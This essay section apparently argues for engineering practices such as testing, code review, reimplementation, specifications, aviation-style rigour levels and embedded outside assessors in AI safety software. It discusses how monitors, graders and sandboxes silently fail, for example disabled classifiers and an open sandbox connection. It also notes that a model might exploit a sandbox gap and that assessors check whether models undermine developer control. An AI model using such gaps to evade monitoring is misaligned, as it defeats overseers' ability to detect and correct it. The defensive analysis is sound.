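The essay relies on examples like these and does not count defects. Researchers could count them, as earlier studies did for Transformers and other general libraries. Those counts are also directly relevant to any safety tool that loads its models through Transformers. The oracle problem could well be worse in interpretability, where researchers often have no independent way of knowing what a neuron does.

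## Which engineering practices reduce defects, and what they cost

The defects described so far needed different remedies. A simple test of Hugging Face's scoring function would have exposed its missing term, but testing individual functions would not have revealed the open connection in Irregular's sandboxes. The usual advice to researchers covers five practices: automated tests, code review, independent reimplementation, hiring research software engineers and writing specifications. The evidence for these practices ranges from decent to almost none, and the best of it comes from commercial software.

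### Automated tests

Automated tests catch defects that make code give a different answer from the one the developer knows to be correct, and they can be rerun after every change. *Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) studied three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that wrote their tests before their code. Before release, their products had a defect density 40 to 90 per cent lower than that of similar projects. The teams estimated that the practice added 15 to 35 per cent to initial development time.

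These teams were not randomly assigned, so they may have been more careful to begin with. They also built products whose correct behaviour they could describe in advance, so the benefit is probably smaller for research code that lacks a test oracle. But much of the code around a model, such as the part that passes answers to a grader, has predictable behaviour.

*Ten simple rules for PIs to integrate Research Software Engineering* (Allen, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2025) recommends running tests automatically after each change, or at least every night or week. It also recommends static analysis, the method Hatton used in T1, which searches code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Static analysis needs no test oracle, but it can't show whether a formula is the right one.

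An extra 35 per cent adds 14 hours to a grader that takes 40 hours to write, which costs very little compared with repeating a training run. It adds only 14 minutes to a 40-minute script, but that time may bring no benefit if the author never opens the script again.

### Code review

A reviewer can notice mistakes that no test covers. Michael Fagan developed formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. Petre and Wilson, who ran two trials of code review with scientists, write that dozens of studies have since shown review to be the most effective way to find defects. But in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), one of the works they cite for this, Bacchelli and Bird found that only a small proportion of review comments at Microsoft concerned defects, and that these were mainly minor slips in logic. The difference may be partly because Fagan's inspectors prepared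 for formal meetings, while modern reviewers usually read a change on screen in their own time. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code within a team.

In the first trial, in August and September 2013, professional developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed code from recent papers in the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*. For *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot*, Petre and Wilson (2013) interviewed 11 of the developers, nine of whom had completed reviews, and four of the code's authors.

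The developers were frustrated, and several called their work a "drive-by" review. Most normally begin a review by running the code, but here they couldn't, and the code often lacked documentation, tests and example data. Few read the accompanying paper closely, and none felt able to judge whether the code carried out the science properly. One did notice that the code he received didn't perform the analysis in the paper.

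The four authors were much happier. They valued the comments on readability, reuse and missing unit tests, and all volunteered for a second round. They probably cared more about code quality than most scientists do, as Petre and Wilson acknowledge.

The pilot didn't count defects, so it can't show that review made any result more correct. It does suggest that a professional developer can improve scientific code without being able to tell whether its results are right. A Mozilla developer who didn't know crystallography could easily have approved Chang's conversion program, because they wouldn't have known which member of each pair should come first. Similarly, the reviewer of a grader needs to know what the grader is supposed to reward.

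In the second trial, described in *Code Review For and By Scientists*, Petre and Wilson (2014) paired groups of scientists with mentors who also wrote scientific software, usually in the same or a related field. Ten groups signed up, and the trial ran from March to June 2014. In the groups that made review a habit, members first watched their mentor review some code and then reviewed one another's. Petre and Wilson concluded that reviewing small changes during development is more likely to succeed than reviewing everything at the end. They suggest starting with three or four pages of code that someone is still changing.

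The main drawback of code review was the time it took. Many teams struggled to fit reviews around funding bids and publication deadlines, and some had to put their code in a shared repository for the first time. The mentors believed that the benefits of review soon outweigh the effort, but nobody measured this.

AI-written code greatly increases the time needed for review. Each engineer on Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged 2,000 lines a day, which would take a careful reviewer nearly seven hours to read at 300 lines an hour. A laboratory that produces code at this rate has to choose what people read, and could reasonably start with graders, sandbox settings and the code that controls what information reaches a monitor.

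### Independent reimplementation

In independent reimplementation, two people write the same program from the same description without seeing each other's code, then compare the results. This can expose a mistake that only one of them made, even if nobody knows the right answer. It is the most direct remedy for silent errors. Much of the best evidence in earlier sections came from such comparisons, including T2 and the tool that checked NVIDIA's training libraries.

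Two programmers working separately can still make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and ran each on a million test cases. Individual versions rarely failed, but different versions failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent. Presumably many students found the same parts of the problem difficult.

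Reimplementing a whole program at least doubles the work of writing it, but a team can reimplement just the part that matters most. METR's time-horizon formula, for example, fits on one line, and a second analyst working from it instead of the existing code would probably have got shorter horizons for the strongest models and asked why. AI agents make a second version much less work, but two copies of the same model are probably more likely to make the same mistake than two people from different laboratories.

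### Research software engineers

A research software engineer sets up and maintains the practices that catch defects, rather than catching one particular type of defect. Allen and colleagues include programming, design, documentation, training and user support in the job. They suggest that a group with only one engineer should arrange code reviews with another group or a central team.

This is advice from experienced people, not a measured effect. The studies of cosmologists and oceanographers described earlier can't separate the engineers' contribution from the effects of extra time and money. After the Mozilla pilot, Petre and Wilson suggested that developers and scientists could work together for longer, so that the developers would come to understand the scientists' incentives and culture. An engineer who belongs to the group has time to learn these.

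The cost is an engineer's salary for several years, which a small university group may be able to afford only by sharing the engineer with other groups. A large AI laboratory can easily afford the salary, but giving the engineer enough authority to delay a training run is probably harder.

### A specification before production

A required specification means that code can't enter production until someone has written down what it must do. A one-page specification might be enough for a grader. It could state what text the grader receives, that this text never includes the chain of thought, and that the grader records a time-out as "no result". Each statement can become an automated test, so the specification provides part of the missing test oracle.

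Some indirect evidence comes from spaceflight. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from written requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The misunderstandings resemble the one between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access. The mismatched requirements show that a program can meet its specification and still be dangerous. Lutz didn't compare projects with and without specifications, so the study can't measure how many defects a specification prevents.

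Writing a specification takes little work, but keeping it up to date and repairing old code to match it take much more. Anthropic needed a month-long freeze to bring its training environments up to a common specification. Allen and colleagues advise defining requirements at the start of a project and revisiting them throughout, which would spread out the work.

### How climate scientists check a change

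Researchers can build careful checks without giving up a research culture, as climate modellers have done. In *Engineering the Software for Understanding Climate Change*, Easterbrook and Johns (2009) studied the developers of the climate model at the Met Office Hadley Centre in Britain. Most of them are climate scientists who also use the model.

The scientists treat a change to the model as an experiment. They predict what the change should do, run the model with and without it, and compare the results with each other and with observations. Colleagues review the change before it goes into the shared version. Some changes, such as reorganising the code, shouldn't affect the results. The two runs should then match bit for bit, so any difference suggests a mistake.

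In 2019, a code reorganisation at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward. If the team had run the old and new reward code on ten stored texts and compared the scores, it would have seen within minutes that every score had changed sign.

The comparison misses defects that were already in the old version, because they affect both runs equally. It may also miss a defect that moves the results in the direction the scientist predicted. The method takes computer time, and an AI laboratory couldn't afford to run its largest training job twice for each change, but it could compare two very small runs.

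Easterbrook and Johns describe one centre's practices and don't isolate their effect on defects. The low defect densities of climate models are consistent with such checks working, but could have other explanations. The practice probably took hold partly because it looks like science, and someone who finds unit tests foreign may be comfortable with a controlled experiment.

### Matching rigour to consequence

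Safety-critical industries check some programs more strictly than others. DO-178C, the standard aviation regulators use to approve aircraft software, assigns software to one of five levels based on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Each condition in a decision must change the outcome by itself |
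| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose an alarm should sound if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, one test in which the alarm sounds could be enough to run every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A requires three tests: one with the aircraft low and its wheels up, one with it low and its wheels down, and one with it high and its wheels up. Level A also requires people other than the developers to carry out more of the checks.

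NASA's software classes run from Class A, which includes software for human spaceflight, down to general office software. Class E covers code that explores a concept or hypothesis, as long as nobody uses it to make decisions about an operational system in Classes A to C. A monitor built for a paper would no longer belong in Class E once a company relied on it.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is especially relevant to safeguards that rarely have to act. It sets four levels of reliability. For such a safeguard, level 1 allows it to fail between one time in 100 and one time in 10 when someone needs it. Level 2 is ten times stricter, and so on up to level 4. Engineers test such safeguards at regular intervals. A hidden fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests, which gives a simple approximation:

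share of time out of action = faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If a monitor silently breaks once every five years, testing it yearly leaves it broken about 10 per cent of the time, and testing it weekly reduces this to about 0.2 per cent. Engineers developed the formula behind these figures for equipment that wears out, but it also applies to software faults with other causes, such as a changed setting, if they arise at a steady rate and stay hidden until the next test. A weekly test request on the contractor platforms would probably have revealed Anthropic's disabled bioweapon classifiers within days instead of eleven months.

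### Which requirements suit a learned system

Much of DO-178C assumes a fixed specification. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. A language model's refusal to help with a weapon comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so developers can't trace that requirement to a line of code. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, since almost any prompt runs almost all of it.

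But the sandbox, the grader and the code that connects a monitor to its data are mostly ordinary software, and many of the documented failures began in that code.

| Requirement | Ordinary code around the model | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Set rigour by the worst consequence | Applies | Applies, but people keep finding new uses for the model |
| Trace each requirement to code | Applies | Doesn't apply |
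| Test against written requirements | Applies | Applies only to samples of behaviour |
| Exercise every statement and decision | Applies | Reveals almost nothing |
| Record and approve each change | Applies | Applies, including changes to data and rewards |
| Have someone independent check the work | Applies | Applies |
| Test safeguards at regular intervals | Applies | Applies, with new tests after each retraining |

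In aviation, if a tool replaces a check that a person would have done, its users need evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the purpose. This rule also applies well to AI systems that review code. Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught a third of the defects behind past incidents. This is a start on that evidence, but by the same estimate the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to keep the other checks.

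### Outside assessors at AI laboratories

Aviation regulators can inspect a manufacturer's records, but outsiders have usually been able only to test an AI laboratory's finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because much of the risk depends on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a monitoring tool and wanted to become an embedded evaluator. Still, the incidents described earlier support the argument, since testing a released model wouldn't reveal that a sandbox had been open months before.

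In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

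METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations.

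| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publication |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
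| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a monitor | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of internal alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists a team of six people and a duration of four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot due to begin in early December. Transluce is accepting no payment for the pilot and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and an OpenAI board committee will receive its full, unredacted findings.

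*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes critics who said that OpenAI's programme gives assessors far less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. These limits could well hide software defects, because employees can warn an outsider about parts of the system that no document mentions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

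These assessments mainly examine behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which includes source code among the resources that assessors may receive if their evaluation needs it. But none of the published plans focuses mainly on code quality. Goodfire's debugging comes closest, and Transluce's review could reveal a harness that scores time-outs as safe. Assessors can find a failing monitor by testing it, without reading its code, but a gap in a sandbox may not show in a model's behaviour until a model uses it.

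Outside scrutiny can also expose defects indirectly, as it did when Anthropic's preparations for METR revealed the gap in its first transcript search.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "the model will not try to escape human control", but less so for claims about software. An assessor could check whether every grader passed a test for access to the chain of thought, when someone last tested each monitor, and how many planted defects the reviewers caught. These checks would show whether some of the evidence for a model's safety is reliable, though they wouldn't show that the model is safe.

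### When rigour should begin

There is a good case against requiring more tests for research code. One scientist in the Mozilla pilot said, "In the business of science, all that matters is the figures." A researcher may write 100 scripts to find one idea that works. If each script needs two hours of tests, the researcher spends 200 hours on testing, mostly for code that will soon be thrown away. That leaves time to try fewer ideas, and some of the untried ones might have made AI safer.

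Developers can also comply with a rule without doing the checking it was meant to ensure. Those who have to reach a coverage target can write tests that run every line but check nothing. An overloaded reviewer can approve a change without reading it, and the record will look the same as after a careful review. If people then trust the code more, this is worse than openly skipping the practice. Kehrer and colleagues accept that some standard practices may not suit research software, and want to adapt them.

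Researchers can wait to apply stricter practices until other people start to depend on their code. Suppose 10 of the group's 100 scripts reach that point, and adding tests then takes four hours per script because whoever wrote it has to remember how it works. The group spends 40 hours instead of the 200 needed to test every script from the start. Researchers can also improve their code gradually. One mentor in Petre and Wilson's second trial advised scientists that whenever they worked on a function, they should check its description and write a test for it.

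The saving depends on somebody noticing when people begin to rely on a script. If the group notices only seven of the ten, three important scripts remain untested. A laboratory could partly automate this task by having its repository flag a script when another team's code first calls it, or when it is first used to train a model meant for release. The first check would miss copied code unless the person or agent who copied it kept a record, as Codex did for D'Oosterlinck.

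People can also depend on a result without using the code. Newspapers in two countries repeated the divorce study's finding without needing another team to run its script. A laboratory should therefore apply the same rule when a number from a disposable script will influence a decision, such as whether to release a model. Comparing the result with Lin and Brown's estimate would have been enough for the divorce study, so the rule need not require a full set of tests.
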